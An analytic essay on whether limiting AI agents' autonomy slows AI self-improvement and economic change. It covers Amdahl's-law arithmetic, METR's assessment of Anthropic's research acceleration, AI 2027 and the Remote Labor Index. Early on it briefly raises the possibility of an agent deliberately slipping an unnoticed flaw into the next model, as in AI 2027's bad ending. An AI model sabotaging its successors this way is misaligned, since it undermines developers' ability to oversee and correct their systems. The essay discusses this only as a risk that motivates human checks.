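Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers) moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group's August update moved the dates slightly earlier. The group estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and that at 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid 2027. It thought the scenario's section on coding in early 2026 had been very accurate, but found no sign that China had merged its AI companies into one national effort, though the scenario had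 this happening by mid 2026.

### A loop inside one company

In AI 2027, no bank, hospital or customer has to trust an agent until late in the story. Alexander explains why this matters in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Skeptics usually expect a shortage of compute to slow AI progress, and factories and regulations to slow AI's use in the economy. If both apply, AI gets a little better, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the extra chips to get a little better still, in a cycle that takes decades.

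AI 2027 avoids the second problem with what Alexander calls a "software-only singularity", in which one company's AI improves its own algorithms on chips the company already has. By the end, the company has a data centre full of superhuman AIs, and the rest of the world has hardly changed. The company might not even sell very good models, because it would rather use its chips for research.

This is a good reply to the objection, because many wasted experiments use few resources and the owner, who is also the developer, gains the most from going faster.

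The reply is weaker for the few actions that matter most, such as starting a big training run. Mistakes can also reach other companies, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The main product of the loop is the next model, and an agent may introduce a flaw into it, by accident or on purpose, that causes no loss anyone notices for months. The flawed model may then help build the one after it. AI 2027's bad ending depends on this kind of error. A sensible company would want people to check that part of the work, and the next question is how much those checks would slow the company down.

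### People as the slow step

Suppose a share h of research time needs a person, and AI does the rest s times as fast. Work that used to take one year now takes h + (1 − h) ÷ s years, so the speed-up is

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI works 20 times as fast as people and 10% of the work still needs a person, research goes about 7 times as fast. If only 2% needs a person, it goes about 14 times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 divided by the share of work that needs a person, which is 10 in the first case and 50 in the second.

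The same limit shows how little human involvement AI 2027 leaves room for.

| Date in the scenario | Who does the research | Speed | Most of the work that can still need a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | People, with help from Agent-1 | 1.5 times | 67% |
| January 2027 | People who each manage a team of Agent-2 copies | 3 times | 33% |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 writes the code and people manage it | 4 times | 25% |
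| September 2027 | Agent-4 does nearly everything | 50 times | 2% |

At 50 times its old speed, the company does a year's research every week. A full-time supervisor would have one working week to follow what used to take a colleague a year.

The feedback loop can also stop speeding up if people must do a fixed share of the research. In the earlier example, each doubling of AI's ability needed 1.5 times as much research as the last but took three quarters as long, because research went twice as fast. If 10% of the work needs a person, doubling the AI's speed from 20 to 40 times human speed raises the overall speed only from 6.9 to 8.2 times. The next doubling of ability then takes 27% longer than the last. If 2% needs a person, the next doubling is still slightly quicker, but the one after it is slower. So the loop keeps accelerating only if the human share keeps shrinking.

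This number combines work that needs a person because AI can't do it well with work that needs a person because the company won't let AI do it alone. The two are separate in the objection, and only the second is withheld control. If agents are bad at choosing research directions, h stays high however much the company trusts them.

In the August update to his forecast, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at leading companies about twice as fast, and that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months. He equated the Automated Coder milestone with a speed-up of about 20 times. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. But engineers can become 20 times as fast only if the work that still needs them, including reading the agents' code, takes less than 5% of their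 old working time. A company that insisted on reading every change carefully could have an AI good enough for the milestone and still get a much smaller speed-up.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds the time for human work to the time for AI work, but the two can overlap. With h at 10% and s at 20, a person's part takes 10% of the original time and the agents' part takes 4.5%. If the agents never have to wait, the project takes 10% of the original time instead of 14.5%, a speed-up of 10 instead of about 7. Two reviewers who split the human work could double that to 20. The work can overlap in a batch of separate experiments, where a researcher can read one result while 50 others run, but not when each decision depends on the last result.

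Waiting for approval can also slow work more than the formula predicts. A five-minute approval takes 15 hours if the agent asks for it at six in the evening and the reviewer arrives at nine the next morning. Requiring prior approval for only a handful of big decisions causes much less delay. A week spent checking the plan for a 60-day training run adds about 12% to the run's length, even if all other work stops during the check.

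Compute is a more serious omission. Experiments take time to run on chips, and faster thinking doesn't speed up the chips. Suppose 20% of research time goes on waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, 2% needs a person, and AI does the rest 20 times as fast. Research then speeds up 3.9 times overall, compared with 14 times without the waiting. Removing the people raises this only to 4.2. If compute is the bottleneck, a company gains little by giving up its last human checks, and people on both sides of the objection are arguing about the wrong constraint.

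Alexander accepts that compute matters but thinks it won't prevent a fast takeoff. He argues that better researchers waste fewer experiments and that faster thinking must help at least somewhat. The AI 2027 team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra compute. Most said somewhat faster, but this is weak evidence because nobody has experienced that situation. The TasteVal results are better support, since Claude Opus 5.5 got more out of its chip time than the best human experts, though only on small problems with clear scores. By contrast, the MIRI essay predicts that combining the work of huge numbers of agents will take a fast-growing share of the compute.

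The formula also assumes that an hour of human review is equally useful however hard the work is to follow. If agents' research becomes harder to understand, careful review will take longer, and raising h from 2% to 4% would cut the speed-up from 14 to 11. A company under pressure could avoid that slowdown by approving work with little checking, and the formula would then give hardly any delay. MIRI's researcher expects engineers in 2027 to still read a lot of code themselves instead of asking an AI what it does. The programmers who approved obviously dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial are a reason to doubt that those engineers would read it closely.

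Finally, people change what they work on. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, considers a case where code and other work are both strictly necessary. If researchers spent half their time on things other than code, they could only double their output even if code took no time to write. But when code takes little time to write, researchers may test many more ideas than before, most of them less promising. They would then produce far more code without making progress much faster, so the amount of code is a poor measure of s or of anything else in the formula.

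### How much do coding agents help?

A blogger who writes as SE Gyges doubted in 2025 that coding agents would speed up research much. AI 2027 claims that they help researchers keep track of many experiments and stop the failing ones early. Gyges replied that a simple line of code can stop a failed experiment, and that researchers can already queue as many experiments on a cluster as they like. Gyges thought the harder problem was knowing which ideas will work, and that nobody could predict when a line of research would produce results. Gyges considered AI 2027's multipliers for research speed wild and optimistic guesses, and the gains from AI so far small and hard to measure.

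A defender of the scenario answered that it already includes part of this concession. In its forecast, superhuman coders remove the bottleneck of writing experiments but not of designing or running them, so 200,000 of these coders make OpenBrain's research only four times as fast in March 2027. Gyges thought even a fourfold speedup was too much.

Gyges was right that the gains are hard to measure. In METR's first trial, published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR's second study included 47 new developers and ten from the first. In February, METR (2026) warned that this study was probably missing the developers and tasks that AI helped most, and said it was redesigning the study. Both trials used older tools than today's, and programmers on open-source projects may gain less than researchers at a company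 that builds the tools.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence about the loop itself. METR's staff spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

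The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

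#### Doubts about the estimate

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The estimate could also prove too low as AI takes over more of the research.

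Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to copy it (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a fair reason, but it means everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement.

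Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures for themselves. In informal polls, people using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with another model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean AI helped Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, meetings included, which Redwood thought very unlikely.

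Still, the two figures may be compatible. If AI did its part of the work 12 times as fast and the whole company went twice as fast, the formula would imply that about 45% of the original research time was spent on work that AI did not speed up. The match is rough, because METR measured how quickly models improved rather than how quickly people worked. But at that share, even a much faster AI could make research at most about 2.2 times as fast. To go ten times as fast, Anthropic would have to get the human share below 10%.

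#### Assistance first, autonomy later

METR's finding counts against the simplest form of the fourth premise. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, not from AI doing research on its own. So AI research can speed up substantially while people remain in charge. METR (2026) had made this point in May, when it criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do the research alone.

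But a doubling is far from a fast takeoff. The jump in AI 2027 needs a 50-fold speed-up, which AI assistance can't provide if people still do nearly half the work. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It also found no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, it was not confident in that result, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

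### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up its research, and the company has had trouble deciding whether its AI has crossed it. Its public report in August said AI had sped up research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

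In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said that from her reading of the evidence Anthropic had crossed it (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

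On November 10, in an amended stock market filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. The policy allows this, since expected speed-ups count as well as observed ones. The statement is therefore a forecast by the company with the best data, made nine days before its shares began trading. Investors may like fast progress, but companies also have legal reasons to disclose risks, so it is hard to say how the upcoming listing affected the wording. McCandlish read METR's report as showing that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

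### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will take over its own development. One could test whether limits on AI agents' control explain this disagreement by asking whose predicted dates would change if every AI company gave its agents full control tomorrow.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts would not change, because their dates already assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. In August, Lifland gave a later date than the group's model did, citing possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of useful training data. In response to METR's report, the newsletter thezvi put reality several months ahead of AI 2027, with AI fully able to improve itself perhaps less than a year away. That forecast would not change either. It is a naive extrapolation, as the newsletter admits, and its weak point is the assumption that AI will move smoothly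 from assisting people to working on its own.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026). Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

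That change of mind is about ability, and mathematics is the field where permission matters least, because a computer can check the proofs. Some AI research is similarly easy to check, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. But a promising result from a small model may disappear in a large one, and finding out can cost millions of dollars in chip time. Progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence of how capable the systems could become, but much weaker evidence of how soon a company would let them plan a large training run alone.

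Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both estimates come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on November 27. They are consistent because they describe different events, and full automation covers far more than AI research. Even a 20% chance is large for an event that would change so much.

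Erdil doesn't seem to be relying on owners to be cautious either. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. On Patel's podcast that April, he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu argued that research needs compute for experiments as well as clever researchers, so adding more AI researchers soon stops helping. If that is right, giving AI full control would do little to bring the date forward, just as removing the last reviewers raised the speed-up only from 3.9 to 4.2 in the example above.

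A deliberate slowdown would change all of these dates. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028.

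Companies could slow down by keeping people involved in more of the research because they fear what the next model might do, rather than because the agents waste money. A company that did this alone would fall far behind. If 10% of its research needed a person and a rival had cut that to 2%, it would move at about half the rival's speed, provided that people rather than chips limited both companies. An agreement among the leading companies would remove most of that disadvantage, but each would need a way to tell whether the others were still checking their agents' work or only clicking "approve".

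## Economic transformation when control is handed over slowly

Economic transformation requires many organizations to trust AI agents, whereas the takeoff in AI 2027 requires only one company to do so. Most of these organizations know little about AI. A hospital that wants an agent to order scans must satisfy its insurers, regulators and doctors, and a small manufacturer must find someone with a free week to set the agent up. The premise that withholding control causes delay should therefore be strongest here, and Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest case for it.

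### Why useful inventions spread slowly

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model can appear overnight, but its economic effects will take decades. Developers must first turn the model into products, which the essay calls innovation. Firms, laws and habits must then change for the products to spread, which it calls diffusion. They think the effects would take decades no matter how fast AI methods improved, because a method brings no benefit until people use it.

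Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from decisions that can badly hurt people. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children face mistreatment. Most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old, and none use the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the lag to safety, since it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail, as hospitals learned from Epic's sepsis tool. Another possible reason is that complicated models may predict a person's future hardly any better than simple ones, in which case an agency loses little by keeping the simple one, whether or not it is cautious.

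Self-driving cars show how caution slows learning as well as use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Driving software also improves with practice, but a mistake on a real road can kill someone, so developers could expand that practice only gradually, which is largely why the technology took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder version of this with agents that book travel or answer customers, whose mistakes do too much harm for them to learn freely by trial and error.

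If they are right, an owner who withholds control slows the agent's learning but doesn't stop it, because the agent can still practise under supervision. Waymo's cars learned with safety drivers on board, and a firm that reviews every payment before it is made collects a record of errors that the agent's developers could learn from.

The historical comparison is with electricity. According to the economic historian Paul David, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, the productivity benefits of electric power took nearly 40 years to show up after Edison's first central generating station. At first, electrification made factories little more efficient. The gains came once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines, given workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

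Early figures for generative AI fit a slow start. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The same study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI, so the total gain was small mainly because they used it for so few hours.

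Radiology may be the best example of a job that has survived predictions that AI would replace it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years. Forecasts now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists still beat AI at some identifiable skill. Radiology is only one job, and the law protects it, but it shows that AI's ability to do a job does not necessarily displace the people who do it.

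### An agent needs no new building

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on a discussion forum in 2026, disputes these comparisons. It argues that AI is more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years, than like the personal computer. A survey of adults also misses companies that run AI inside their own software, and probably the heaviest individual users. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that each product would still need a lot of hand-written code. The reply points out that Claude has written about 90% of Claude Code, so AI now speeds up innovation as well as invention.

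On timing, though, the reply's author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The main disagreement is over how large the change will eventually be, and the reply argues that slow institutions tell us little about the technology they are adopting. That is a fair point, but it doesn't shorten the expected delay.

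Electrification is still a useful comparison, but approvals are easier to redesign than factories. A firm that adds agents without changing its approval procedure may gain as little as early factory owners gained from electricity, because every payment still needs the same signatures. Factory owners had to move walls and machines, whereas a firm can redesign its approvals by changing a policy and some software settings, as Anthropic did for most new Claude Code users in a single day in August. Persuading auditors and insurers to accept the new policy takes longer, but it seems unlikely to take 40 years.

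New firms can skip the redesign. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to let one person operate at the scale of a traditional start-up. A firm founded this year can decide from the start which of its agents' actions a person will see, while an old one has departments whose only job is approval. If firms built around agents started with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have half of it in under six years, even if no existing firm changed.

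A new firm still needs other people to cooperate. Its bank can refuse to let the agent log in, a state can refuse it a licence, and customers can decline to buy. Firms built around agents are therefore likely to spread quickly in markets such as software and online advertising, and slowly in medicine and banking, where new firms must follow the same rules as old ones.

### When checking limits output

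So far the delay has come from owners who are slow to adopt agents. Firms that adopt them eagerly can also be limited by the time their staff have to check the work. As an invented example, suppose ten lawyers each work 40 hours a week, and a contract takes eight hours to draft and one hour to check. The lawyers produce about 44 contracts a week. If agents draft at almost no cost and the lawyers only check, they can produce 400.

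An agent that drafts ten times faster would not raise output, because the lawyers already spend every hour checking. If the agents' contracts take two hours each to check, perhaps because the lawyers have to work out why each clause is there, output falls to 200 contracts. If they take one hour each but three quarters are routine enough to go out unread, output rises to 1,600. Beyond a certain drafting speed, the firm's output depends on how quickly it can check contracts and how many it is willing to send out unchecked.

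#### An economy short of checkers

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the whole economy on this limit. In their model, the cost of doing a task with AI falls fast as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of having a person verify the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the measurability gap, and expect it to widen as agents improve. They note that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can judge in seconds.

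They sort work into four zones by these two costs. The examples in the table are illustrations, not theirs.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone (matching invoices to orders) | Runaway risk zone (a ten-year investment plan) |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone (fitting a kitchen) | Pure tacit zone (calming a family quarrel) |

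The theory differs from the objection in the runaway risk zone, where checking is too expensive. A cautious owner would keep such work away from agents, but Catalini and colleagues expect many owners to use agents anyway and skip the checks, because the owner keeps the savings while other people bear part of the losses.

The earlier break-even rule shows how this happens. A firm that loses $2,000 per error has good reason to stop its $4 reviews once the agent makes only one error in 1,000 payments. But if each error also costs customers and suppliers $8,000, a review saves everyone together $8, and the firm should have kept reviewing. Output grows faster than it would under careful checking, while hidden losses pile up. Owners don't withhold control in this case, but the growth they record may not be real.

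The number of people who can check agents' work may also shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, and agents are taking over those parts. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where people used AI mainly to replace work rather than assist with it. If the decline lasts, firms could be short of experienced reviewers in ten or fifteen years, when agents are doing much more of the work.

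The weakest point in the theory is the assumption that checking must stay slow because people are slow. Ordinary code can confirm a supplier's bank details for almost nothing, and a spending cap makes many checks unnecessary. Catalini and colleagues themselves describe experts turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. If that works, AI should learn to check as well as to produce, which would relieve the shortage. They answer that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks, and the July results of the Remote Labor Index, described below, give this claim some support.

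#### Jobs that hold up the rest

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), as summarised by Catalini and colleagues, have a more general version of this idea. They model production as a chain of tasks that all have to be done, so the tasks AI can't do become "weak links" that limit total output. Catalini and colleagues think verification will be the last weak link, so that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of human oversight will prevent runaway growth.

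Weak links limit how far growth can go, but whether the next decade feels transformed depends mostly on how fast people hand over the other tasks. Suppose AI takes on half of all work at negligible cost, every product needs both halves in fixed proportions, and the people it frees move to the other half. Output then doubles and stops. If the change takes 30 years, it adds about 2.3% a year to growth. If it takes ten, it adds about 7% a year, which would be far outside the range of recent decades. If people did only 1% of the work, output would be capped at 100 times today's, by the same arithmetic as for AI research.

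Forecasts of AI's total economic effect vary widely. Restrepo (2025) models a future in which AI eventually does every task that growth depends on. In this model, total wages end up no lower than before, but workers' share of income falls towards zero, and growth follows the supply of computing power. Acemoglu (2025) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and by less than 0.53% after accounting for AI's difficulty in learning tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. The two could both be right if the handover is slow enough, because Acemoglu covers a single decade and Restrepo describes a distant endpoint.

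### One trend, several dates

In this example, again with invented numbers, an agent gets 2% of its payments wrong today, and its error rate halves every six months. As before, a review costs $4 and catches 80% of errors. The time until reviews are no longer worth their cost is six months multiplied by the number of halvings needed to get from 2% to the break-even rate.

Suppose also that a department does nothing but check this agent's payments, which come in five sizes, and spends a fifth of its time on each size. The last column shows how many payments the same staff could handle, in the same mix, once they stop checking each size.

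| Loss from an error | Checking stops paying below | When the agent gets there | Payments the staff can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 error in 40 | Already there | 1.25 times as many |
| $2,000 | 1 in 400 | 1.5 years | 1.7 times |
| $20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 3.2 years | 2.5 times |
| $200,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 4.8 years | 5 times |
| $2 million | 1 in 400,000 | 6.5 years | No longer limited by staff |

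Although the agent improves at one steady rate, owners with different amounts at stake should stop supervising it at times up to six and a half years apart. Each tenfold increase in the possible loss delays that point by about 20 months. No single year is therefore a sensible answer to when AI will be trusted with payments.

The gains also come late. The staff's capacity rises two and a half times in roughly the first three years, then doubles again in the next year and a half, because each release frees them from a larger share of the remaining checking. An economy that behaved like this department would look unremarkable for a while and then speed up, so slow early growth would be poor evidence that the eventual gains will be small.

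Progress may be slower than the example assumes. In the Princeton team's airline tests, the share of failed runs halved only about every 13 months. At that pace, the small bills would take a little over three years and the largest transfers about 14. Nobody knows whether an error rate that has fallen from 80% to 20% will fall as smoothly from 2% to 0.0002%. The last errors may be unusual ones, such as being fooled by a clever forgery, and may fall at a different rate.

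#### Reaching the standard and proving it

The table gives the dates on which the agent becomes good enough, but its owner still has to verify that it is. A firm that makes 250,000 payments a year would need almost five years to collect the 1.2 million error-free payments that the strictest standard requires. If its agent gets a new underlying model every six months, each version handles 125,000 payments. Even if none had errors, they would only show that the error rate is below about one in 42,000.

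Fast progress therefore makes it harder to build the track records that would justify trust. The firm could count the old version's payments as evidence about the new one, but only by assuming that the new version is no worse in any way that matters. Or firms could pool their records, as an insurer would. Ten firms of this size would make 1.25 million payments in six months, enough to test each version while it is still in use. Publishing the pooled figures could affect the date as much as the next improvement in the models.

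#### Moving a task to the earlier date

An owner who limits the loss from an error can hand over control sooner. In the example, a cap that cuts the worst loss from $2 million to $2,000 brings the handover forward by five years, with no change to the agent.

Sometimes a firm can do this without giving up the large transfer. The agent sends a new supplier $2,000, and the software releases the rest only after the supplier confirms by phone that the money has arrived. This guards against a mistyped account number, but not against paying for goods that never come or against a thief who has intercepted the supplier's calls and confirms the payment.

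Other work can't be capped. A doctor can't prescribe a thousandth of a treatment to see whether it was the wrong choice, and an engineer can't build a thousandth of a bridge. The pace of transformation depends on how much of the economy's work can be capped, as paying bills can, and no one seems to have measured that.

### What 2026's figures can settle

The Remote Labor Index is the most striking evidence that agents' abilities are growing. It tests whether they can complete real freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement, a floor plan or a ring design, well enough for a paying client to accept. The index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. People compare each result with what a paid professional delivered.

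When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise came from better tools. In the July tests, agents had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft and sent it back.

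A client can profit from an agent with such scores without trusting it. The projects are worth $600 each on average. Suppose the client spends $150 on an agent's attempt, which was the spending limit for Fable 5 in July, pays $30 to have someone check the result, and hires a person for $600 whenever it isn't good enough. If the agent succeeds on 15.8% of projects, the average cost is $685, which is more than hiring the person at once. At 41.3%, it is about $532. The best agents passed the break-even point of 30% some time this autumn, if the invented $30 for checking is about right.

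That $30 matters a great deal. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge that opened both versions in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The AI judge was accurate on the older models used to calibrate it but too lenient on newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%. So at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed, and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects, were not good enough.

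In one case, GPT-5.5 was asked for an architectural image of a redesigned bathroom. It delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A checker had to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but a client relying on it would have paid for a lot of bad work. This supports Catalini and colleagues' claim that having AI check AI can give false confidence, at least for now.

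The index has limits even as a measure of ability. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores on it to go with real usefulness, but think its tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. Epoch AI, where both work, later gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Employees often have to work out for themselves what a freelancer's brief would specify.

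#### Productivity

The official statistics are much less dramatic. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. So productivity grew faster in the latest year than it did on average from 2007 to 2019, but no faster than the average since late 2019, a period that began before ChatGPT existed.

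Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Restrepo's model predicts a decline, but the share had been falling since about 2000. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, revised up from 3.4%, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Spending on business equipment grew at a rate of 21.8%. Much of that growth comes from buying computers for AI, which raises output even if no agent ever does useful work on them.

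The index's 41.3% is compatible with growth of 2.1%, so the two figures don't show that caution is holding the economy back or that the index is hype. Suppose a tenth of all work resembled the index's projects, and firms handed 41% of that to agents. Output per hour would rise by about 4%. Spread over five years, that is about 0.8 points a year, roughly the size of the latest revision to the second quarter's growth rate, from 1.4% to 2.1%. A real change of that size would be hard to see in any single year. The dates don't match either, since the third quarter ended in September and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

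The two figures also measure different stages of the process, the index the first and productivity the last. Narayanan pairs each stage with a kind of evidence: benchmarks to test methods, trials to measure how much products help their users, surveys to track early adoption, and economic statistics to show how firms adapt in the last stage. Owners decide how much control to give agents between the first and last stages, and neither figure measures those decisions.

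A better measure would be the share of agents' work, by value, that takes effect before a person has seen it. Anthropic's sample of tool calls comes closest, but it counts actions, not their value. If the share by value rose quickly while productivity stayed flat, withheld control could not be the main cause of the delay. If it stayed near zero in finance and medicine while trials showed large gains there, the objection would look much stronger.

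### A forecast with an exception for mathematics

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis, a researcher who thinks today's methods won't lead to human-level AI, expected language models to become very useful tools by the 2030s and nothing more. Their skill would not extend far beyond fields where results are easy to verify. They might make an experienced programmer as productive as one with a team of juniors, but they would not carry out whole tasks alone, an ability Ruthenis considered "required for actual transformative consequences" (Ruthenis, 2025).

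Ruthenis did not expect AI to solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, the consequences would be hard to estimate and might invalidate the forecast's other predictions.

The proofs of 2026 come close to triggering that clause. An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in the spring, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Mathematicians still have plenty of open questions, so mathematics isn't "solved". But Ruthenis had also predicted that reports of AI models making discoveries by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, and for mathematics that prediction was wrong.

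The proofs weaken the central argument less, because Ruthenis expected AI to do best in fields where results are easy to verify, such as mathematics. A mathematician also worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so the case is closer to an expert using a very good tool than to an agent working alone. Ruthenis doubted that faster proofs would bring deep changes even within mathematics, since it is hard to check which ideas are worth pursuing. It is too early to know whether they will.

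The Remote Labor Index is a bigger problem for the forecast. No program can certify that an advertisement is good or that a client will like a ring, yet the AI success rate on such projects rose from one in 40 to two in five in about a year. This also weakens the assumption behind Acemoglu's lower estimate, that AI will struggle wherever success has no clear measure. AI is progressing in these fields, though less reliably than in mathematics, and the misleading bathroom picture shows what can go wrong.

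Ruthenis also seems to have overrated the need for autonomy. The lawyers who check every contract still produce nine times as many as before, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled mainly through AI that assists people. AI tools can raise an economy's output a lot if their work is quick to check. Ruthenis's argument is stronger for work that takes almost as long to check as to do. If a contract took four hours to check instead of one, the ten lawyers would produce 100 a week, a little more than twice as many as without AI. They could produce more only by sending out contracts unread.
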